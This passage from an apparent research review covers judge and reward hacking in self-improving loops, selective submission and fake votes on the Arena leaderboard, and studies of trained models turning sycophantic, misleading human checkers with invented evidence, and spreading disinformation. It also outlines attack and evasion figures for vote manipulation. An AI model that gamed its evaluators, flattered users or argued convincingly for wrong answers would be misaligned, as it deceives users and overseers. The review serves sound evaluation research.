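Two proposals apply similar ideas to software agents. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a hidden test that tells the agent only whether its change was accepted, so the agent can't target the hidden score. The final evaluation is kept separate from this test. *PACE* (2026) points out that loops usually accept a change because its score is higher, without a statistical test. Even with a statistical test, errors add up over many rounds. A test that wrongly accepts 5% of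 useless changes has a 64% chance of accepting at least one over 20 rounds of such changes.

### Work with no answer key

For essays and research plans, the remaining defences are expert spot checks, fresh judges, limits on the number of rounds, and outside tests of the winners. There is less evidence for each of these.

Spot checks can reveal which way a judge errs. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), one of the researchers labelled 48 pairs of claims and sources without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge of factual support agreed with the researcher 80% of the time. In seven of the nine disagreements, it accepted a source that was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. This test doesn't show whether regular spot checks would stop a loop from exploiting that leniency.

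An expert who reads a few winning candidates can catch a common trick but may miss a rare one. If 20% of winning candidates rely on a trick the expert would recognise, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. But if the expert reads 30 and finds no such trick, the true share could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a fresh judge can detect exploitation. It trained models to answer health questions, using different judges for the reward. It scored the answers with GPT-4o-mini, then again with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company.

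| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| A panel of judges | 36.4 | 35.5 |

The first three models had looked equally good, but the fresh judge scored them almost five points apart. The models trained with GPT judges lost the most, which suggests that they had learned to produce what GPT models rate highly. But a fresh judge won't reveal errors it shares with the old one, as happened with Zhou's panel, and it stops being fresh once its scores affect what the loop keeps. Rotating judges may spread the risk. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows that rotation makes leaderboards steadier at no extra cost per item, but it doesn't test rotation against an optimiser that tries to exploit the judges.

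The evidence for limiting the number of rounds is only indirect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints the answers had to meet. The answers ended up worse than at the start, and on instruction-following tasks the loss grew with every round. Fewer rounds would have limited the damage, but showing the judge the constraints would have addressed the cause. No experiment here establishes a generally safe number of rounds.

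Outside tests of the winners, such as the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's proposals, are the most convincing check. But those tests came after the loop had finished, so they couldn't correct it.

### When to stop

A stopping rule needs evidence other than the judge's score. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a very small model on grade-school maths with a larger model as the judge. Over 150 steps, the share of held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

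Accuracy on the training problems was misleading. In the same runs it rose from 24% to a peak of 39%, mostly because the model's random attempts became more like its most likely answer. When Wang measured only that most likely answer on held-out problems, accuracy had barely improved. A held-out check should therefore produce answers the same way the finished system will.

A flat held-out score is not enough to prove exploitation. Wang's smallest model made no clear progress even when rewarded for correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, though a somewhat larger one gained about five points. Exploitation is a better explanation when the judge's score rises and the held-out score doesn't. The loops in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* use a similar warning sign, a pass rate that rises on the training cases but not on the hidden ones. However, they halt only after three rounds with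 no gain on the training cases, so a loop that keeps finding new ways to raise its training pass rate would never halt.

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the simple alternative of stopping after two consecutive falls in the held-out score and returning to the best version so far. They simulated many training runs, some of which began to exploit the reward partway through.

| Stopping rule | Exploiting runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped by mistake |
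|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive held-out falls | 99% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point, halfway through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38% | 25% |

Stopping after a single fall ended many more runs, and waiting for four falls rarely ended any. These figures overstate how well the rule works, because the researchers designed the exploiting runs to rise and then fall. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy mostly stayed flat, so a rule that waits for a fall might never stop the run. A second rule, such as stopping after three rounds without a new best score, covers that case.

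Even a poor stopping rule can be better than none. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the true score peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and drops to 0.449 by step 60, while the score used in training keeps rising. Stopping when the true score stops improving gives 0.560 on average. Stopping when the training score levels off gives 0.547, which is still much better than running to the end.

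This invented example combines the two held-out rules. A loop rewrites a prompt for extracting data from invoices. A judge compares the outputs in pairs, and the original prompt stays in the pool with its rating fixed at 1000. After each round, a program runs the leading prompt on the same 400 hidden invoices and counts the correct results. The loop never sees these counts. Before starting, the developer decides to stop when the count falls twice in a row or goes three rounds without a new high, and to keep the version with the highest count.

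| Round | Leader's rating | Hidden invoices correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1000 | 200 (50%) | Start |
| 1 | 1060 | 216 (54%) | Continue |
| 2 | 1110 | 232 (58%) | Continue |
| 3 | 1150 | 244 (61%) | Continue |
| 4 | 1190 | 240 (60%) | First fall, continue |
| 5 | 1240 | 228 (57%) | Second fall, stop and return to round 3 |

The drop in accuracy isn't visible in the ratings. The round 5 prompt is rated 90 points above the round 3 prompt, so the judge should prefer its output about 63% of the time, even though it gets 16 fewer invoices right.

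The first fall, of four invoices, could easily be chance. To test the total fall since round 3, the developer can compare results invoice by invoice. Suppose 30 invoices went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Smaller falls can trigger the rule by chance. If quality is flat and the scores vary only at random, any three scores in a row will be in falling order one time in six. Stopping then does little harm, because the developer keeps the best version and the loop wasn't improving anyway.

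For essays or research plans, the developer could replace the count of correct invoices with experts' blind preferences between the leader's output and the original's. With 50 comparisons per round, each result would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the developer could detect only large changes.

The 61% from round 3 is probably a little too high, because it is the best of six noisy results. To get a fair figure, the developer runs that prompt once more, on invoices that no earlier round has used.

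## Private testing and selective submission on public leaderboards

A developer can enter many versions of a new model on a public leaderboard under codenames, see how voters rate each one, and publish only the winner. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, with voters as the judge. Because the ratings are noisy, the highest one tends to overstate how good the model is.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

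A visitor to Arena types a request, reads two anonymous answers, and can then vote for either, call a tie or mark both as bad (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026). The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

Arena filters the votes before it calculates ratings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one filter that limits the number of votes kept on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the user asks the models who they are.

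Some models appear in far more battles than others, so since July 2025 Arena's Bradley–Terry fit has given less weight to common kinds of battle. This is fairer to rarely shown models, but it widens the margins of error.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from battles that begin as ordinary chats with a single model. It turns 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. In these battles, users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimates both biases when it fits the ratings and removes their effect.

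The top ten models on Arena's overall list for 31 August to 6 September 2026 were within 15 points of each other, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site.

| Place | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 |
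| 22 | Qwen3.8 Max | 1480 ± 6 | 13,346 |

Fable 5.1 had just joined the list, and its margin of error covered nearly the whole of the top ten.

### How much luck adds to the best of ten

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 8 points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the top version's rating will be about 12 points too high on average (1.54 × 8).

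A standard error of 8 corresponds to a margin of ±16. Models with about 1,500 to 1,900 votes had margins of that size on Arena's coding and web-development lists that week. On the overall list, models with about 3,000 votes had a standard error closer to 5.

| Versions tested | Average excess, standard error 8 | Average excess, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points | 7.7 points |
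| 27 | 16.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 18.0 points | 11.2 points |

No user would notice a 12-point difference in quality, but on the September list it would lift a model from 22nd place to level with tenth. Luck can also put the weaker of two developers ahead. If one developer tests ten versions, each 10 points weaker than a rival's only entry, and every rating has a standard error of 8, the highest-rated of the ten will outrank the rival about 60% of the time.

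The effect matters much less when models' scores are far apart. On the web-development list, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1797 points and the third-placed model had 1688, so luck of this size could not explain why Astra ranked higher.

As in the invoice example, a retest removes the error. The luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to new ones, so the winner's rating on new votes alone will on average equal its true strength. If the leaderboard pools old and new votes, the error shrinks more slowly. With as many new votes as old ones, it falls from 12 points to 6, and with nine times as many new votes as old ones, it falls to about 1.

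Fresh votes don't remove real differences in how much voters like each version. Suppose the true ratings of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, with the same standard error of 8. The highest-scoring version will then score about 33 points above the average version. About 29 of those points are real and will remain however many new votes are collected. But they may come from better answers or from a style that Arena's voters enjoy, which new voters will enjoy too.

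### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In April 2025, researchers from several universities and Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed study of how developers use the leaderboard. It draws on 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

To find private tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the codenamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, and none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker.

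The researchers also ran their own test of how much private testing helps. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. The standard errors were about 11 points each, so luck would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version.

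Developers also collect data from private versions. A developer that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. When another company hosted the model, the developer could often get only published data or, on request, 20% of the data involving its model. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts when it had one version on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. The study estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data over the whole period and Google 19.2%. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

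### What happens when models disappear

Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles, usually without announcement. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones.

A removed model keeps its old results but gets no new ones, which is a problem if users' prompts change. For example, the share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The rating of a model that was good at Russian but removed early would not have reflected that skill.

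The researchers simulated the effect of removing a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the second. When D was removed halfway through, the final ranking changed completely. B finished too high because it kept its early wins over D and didn't face D in the second half, when most tasks favoured D. Win rates between real models seldom reverse so sharply from one kind of task to another, so the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking but not how much they distorted Arena's.

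Removing models can also split the rest into groups that are rarely or never matched against each other, which makes ratings hard to compare across groups. Co-Scientist's separate groups of hypotheses have the same problem. In another simulation, with seven models and few links between them, the fitted ratings put the four weakest models in the wrong order.

### Training on Arena data

More Arena data could help a developer build a better model, or just fit the leaderboard. To measure the gain, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

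| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. This fits the paper's claim that the gains are specific to Arena, but doesn't prove it, because a model can get much better at answering users' requests without learning more facts. A test of open-ended answers to prompts from outside Arena would have been more informative.

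Arena's prompts also repeat. In about 197,000 conversations that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Arena says that around 70% of prompts each month are fresh and that no model can therefore predict which prompts it will get. But a developer can benefit from knowing which topics and languages are common, even without knowing the exact prompts.

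### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the company's former name, promises some changes but disputes most of the findings.

The company points out that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Under that policy, from LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, developers could test unreleased models anonymously, get the results privately and withdraw a model. The policy did not mention testing many versions at once, so a small lab reading it would not have learned that it could enter 27 versions.

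**Favouritism.** LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as LMArena's systems can handle, and that large labs test more because they build more. It also says that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That count includes image models. The paper counts four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard and says that all were part of its experiment. Even when every developer has the same permission to test, companies that can afford to build many versions have an advantage.

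An early version of the paper's simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from selective submission. LMArena replied that this figure depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This agrees with the table above, where the best of 50 equal versions gains 11.2 points if the standard error is 5.

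*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, adds that the paper's simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. LMArena argues that only the luck is a bias, that fresh votes remove it, and that a benchmark is meant to find the best version. According to The Decoder, the researchers replied that assuming equal versions is unrealistic because real ones often differ in ability.

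The two sides are largely measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points are the gain from luck alone, while the paper's larger figures also include the gain from choosing a version that voters really prefer. The revised paper gives inconsistent totals, about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 for 10 in another. By the same arithmetic, 50 points would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and 100 would require about 65. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their private versions differed.

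LMArena correctly says that the scores of two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B didn't really differ, since their margins of error overlapped. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who may publish the higher score still benefits from the chance difference between them.

The company puts the share of open models at 40.9% and says the paper's figure of 8.8% leaves out open-weight models such as Llama. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to the company's figure.

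**Unequal sampling.** LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience. This explains the imbalance, but developers whose models already rank highly still get more data to improve them.

**Training on Arena data.** LMArena fairly objects that a 112% gain on ArenaHard is weak evidence of how people would vote, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge. The paper anticipates this objection by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's, but that figure comes from ordinary models, not models trained for the test.

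In their slides for the NeurIPS conference later that year, Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated all their main findings, including the benefits of private testing and the risk from training on Arena data. The conference abstract no longer names the companies.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of selective submission is Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Meta praised one of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, and mentioned "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place, but the version that users could download was a different one.

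Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and promised to rate the downloadable version. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers in the published battles.

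The downloadable version of Maverick did much worse, ranking 32nd on 11 April according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Picking the luckiest of 27 equal versions can't plausibly explain such a fall. The experimental version also stayed popular. It still ranks ninth in a sample calculation that comes with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking program, and uses votes released in July. Voters really did like it, so more votes would not have exposed the problem, and only testing the model that Meta released could have done so.

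Meta said that it experiments with many versions of its models and that the Llama 4 version it submitted to Arena had been optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

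### Which rules have changed

Arena revised its policy in May 2025 and several times after that. The table compares the May 2024 version with LMArena (2025) and the October 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Subject | May 2024 | May 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several private versions | Not mentioned | Allowed, no stated limit | Allowed, no stated limit |
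| Rating after private tests | No special label | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if more than 10 versions were tested in parallel | "Preliminary" until there are enough fresh votes, after any anonymous test |
| Sampling of public models | No stated formula | Top ten shown more often | Usually uniform, with adjustments |
| Retired models | No public list promised | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |
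| Release of votes | 20% | All leaderboard votes from July 2025 | "Portions" of the data |

The label now covers models from developers that tested only a few versions, which is an improvement. But the October policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether the old ones still count. Arena has dropped old votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

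Another rule addresses the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a rating on the public list before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let developers choose the standing instructions for a public model under test, but the October version omits this.

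*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. Arena has adopted the public list of retired models and made its sampling somewhat fairer. It has not adopted the two that would limit selection most, which are publishing the score of every private version and capping the number tested at once, for example at three. The fifth was to retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, which Arena doesn't promise in its current policy.

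Giving more weight to rarely shown models helps balance the ratings, but it doesn't distribute the data more evenly. It also can't supply votes on new kinds of prompt for a model that has already left the leaderboard.

Outsiders can check less than the 2025 promise would have allowed. The ranking program is public, but anyone with only some of the votes can't reproduce the published ratings exactly. A list of all private tests would be more useful for dealing with selective submission, because a reader who knew that a rating was the best of 27 private tests could take that into account.

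### Arena as a business

In 2024, LMSYS said that Arena's only funding was unconditional gifts of money and computing. Arena is now a company that earns money from the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. The money comes from AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users.

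Paid private testing creates a conflict of interest. Sacra, an investment research firm, warns in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that because the same labs pay for private tests and compete on the public leaderboard, even the appearance of favouritism could damage trust in the leaderboard.

Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* summarises Arena's defence, which is that voters don't know which models they are comparing and that only these anonymous votes affect the official rankings. Sacra puts the number of private tests at more than 300.

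Anonymous voting helps guard against voters favouring a paying customer, since they can't tell which answer is the customer's. But the customer can still learn more than its rivals about what voters like. Under the current rules, a developer could pay for a detailed analysis, adjust its model, test several new versions and publish the most popular one. Its higher rating would come from real votes, and new votes would confirm it.

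## What voters reward and how votes are faked

Selective submission requires many versions of a model, but even a single version can rise on a leaderboard without giving better answers. Voters may honestly prefer something other than quality, such as a cheerful tone. People who want a particular model to win can also cast dishonest votes. Collecting more honest votes only measures voters' taste more precisely. Leaderboard operators have to block dishonest votes or find and remove them.

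### Length, formatting and tone

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of answers on Arena, then calculated how often answers in each tone won.

| Tone of the answer | Wins against neutral | Wins against very positive |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | – |
| Positive | 59% | 45% |
| Neutral | – | 36% |
| Negative | 36% | 22% |
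| Very negative | 54% | 43% |

Very negative answers probably beat neutral ones because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. The figures don't account for which models wrote the answers, so very positive answers may win partly because they come from better models. Longer answers may also win partly because strong models write more. Arena adds style to its rating formula to separate the effect of style from the strength of the model.

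### Adding style to the ratings

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, only the strengths of models i and j affect the chance that i wins. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term for length:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ − γz))

where z measures how much longer i's answer is than j's, and γ measures how strongly length affects votes. We fit γ and all the strengths together. Headers, lists and bold text each get a similar term.

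To calculate z, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the values of γ are comparable.

Suppose models A and B are compared 400 times, and for simplicity let z be 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

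| Longer answer | Matches | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| B's | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 220 | 180 |

The ordinary fit uses only the totals and puts A about 35 points ahead. The adjusted fit has to match both of the first two rows. If b is A's lead in strength, then

b + γ = ln(180/120) = 0.405
b − γ = ln(40/60) = −0.405

so b is 0 and γ is 0.405. The two models are equally strong, and A was ahead only because it wrote the longer answer in three matches out of four.

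On Arena in August 2024, γ was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for any other feature. If the rescaled lengths have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had an advantage of about 43 rating points, enough to win 56% of votes between equal models. The γ for lists was higher, at 0.111, when LMSYS left length out of the fit, so most of their apparent appeal came from appearing in longer answers.

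The adjustment dropped GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

When Chen and colleagues added tone and emojis to the analysis in April 2025, length still had the largest effect (γ = 0.238), compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone. Emojis made almost no difference. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

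Arena still adjusts for style, according to its FAQ. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, which matters if voters favour the answer that appears first.

### What the adjustment can't remove

Suppose A's longer answers in the example won because they included a useful step that its shorter ones left out. The votes would be the same, so the fit would still attribute A's whole lead to length, even though voters were rewarding better work. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step explanations can make an answer both longer and better. A randomised trial that showed voters the same content at different lengths could help, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

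The fit also needs variation in which model writes the longer answer. If A had written the longer answer in all 400 matches, the fit could not separate strength from length using only the votes between A and B. It would have to estimate γ from matches between other models, where the voters and prompts might differ.

Traits that nobody has measured still affect the rating. The 2024 version had no term for tone, so any advantage a model gained from a cheerful tone stayed in its rating. Neither version has a term for flattery, unjustified confidence or invented facts, which are harder to count than headers and can do more harm.

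### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so this was not training on head-to-head results, but a user who likes agreement may also prefer the more agreeable of two answers.

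OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Since training had already aimed at approval, users' approval in the trial was not an independent check. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy.

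The company has since promised to block releases over such behaviour even when trial results look good. Its account gives no figures and does not separate the effects of the individual changes, so we can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

### More convincing to human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward usually comes from a reward model trained on people's choices.

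In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model built from Arena votes and once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. In a programming task, they rewarded another small model when its program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

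The researchers then hired 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
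| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed after training, but the model gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

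*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious faults in the code of the paper it questions. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The model being trained was given only the start of each passage, which left out necessary information in 86 to 88% of cases, so the best it could do was guess and argue well.

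In a re-run of the version that used Arena votes, with a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the other two versions. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may explain why the programs became hard to read. The three authors accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

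People in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers after the model's training, but the objection weakens the claim that ordinary training causes this. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the reward nor the model has access to the facts. Voters who ask Arena about an unfamiliar subject also can't check the answer, so a reward model trained on their votes may learn to favour whatever sounds right.

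### Winning over simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models directly on the results of competitions for approval. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages.

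One training method had the model imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second also had it predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content before and after training. The table gives the results for the second method, with each model's win rate against its untrained version.

| Task | Harm measured | Qwen wins | Share harmful | Llama wins | Share harmful |
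|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | False claims about the product | 50.5% | 0.9 → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3 → 2.6% |
| Elections | Disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7 → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1 → 6.4% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7 → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0 → 25.0% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7 → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8 → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6 → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0 → 1.4% |

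Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, it changed a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80.

The clearest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. By contrast, Llama's posts became more accurate and more popular with the audience.

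The sales result is much weaker than it sounds. Llama made false claims in 14% more pitches, but that was only about three more out of 1,024. Even if each of those had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.3 points of a gain of nearly six. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing. Qwen made more false claims without winning noticeably more often.

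The abstract also combines results from different models and methods. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from the imitation method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the method with comments. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing participants pairs of sales texts from Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This supports using a simulated audience to predict what people choose, at least for sales. The test did not compare honest texts with dishonest ones, so it doesn't show whether the false claims helped.

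### How a fake vote affects models that didn't play

Fake votes can raise a model's rating without any change to the model. Min and colleagues studied them in a simulation built on about 1.7 million past Arena votes for 129 models, rather than on the real leaderboard.

At the time, Arena had more than 190 models, and each appeared in only about 1% of matches, so an attacker who voted only in the target's matches would have little influence. But votes in other matches also affect the target's rating, as in the earlier example where A lost 40 points because C beat B. These votes can also move the target up a place by lowering the rating of the model just above it.

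Min and colleagues first tested an easy case, in which the attacker could see the names of both models. After 20,000 votes, which would be 1.2% of the record, six small models rose by about four places on average if the attacker used only matches that included the target, and by about ten if the attacker used every match. The target still rose by five or six places when it appeared in none of the new matches.

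In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker had to guess which models had written the answers. The target model rose about five places on average when the attacker had the full voting record, and about three with only the public ratings. Releasing every vote, as LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* once promised, would therefore help attackers as well as people checking the ratings.

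The paper reports that a few hundred fake votes can improve a model's rank, but the larger gains took thousands, and its main tests used models ranked well below the top. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, estimated the effort needed to change a model's rank near the top. Its simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared.

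| Change in place | Fake votes | Prompts the attacker had to send |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

Fake votes change a model's rating more when the model is new and has few votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lists a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 matches against equally strong opponents, 50 fake wins raise its rating by about 17 points, assuming the opponents' ratings stay fixed. That increase is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on the September 2026 list. With 20,000 genuine votes, the same 50 fake wins would add less than one point.

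### Defences against fake votes

Hiding the models' names is not enough to prevent faked votes. Arena already discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name, but software can also identify a model from its ordinary writing. In the Google study, simple software could recognise a target model's answers more than 95% of the time.

Min and colleagues tested three further defences. One suspends users who give the same response many times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack but does little against an attacker who votes less repetitively.

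Another detection method compares each user's votes with the normal voting pattern. It detected two kinds of attack well, but its detection rate for one of them fell to 20% when the attacker behaved more like an ordinary user. Behaving this way reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

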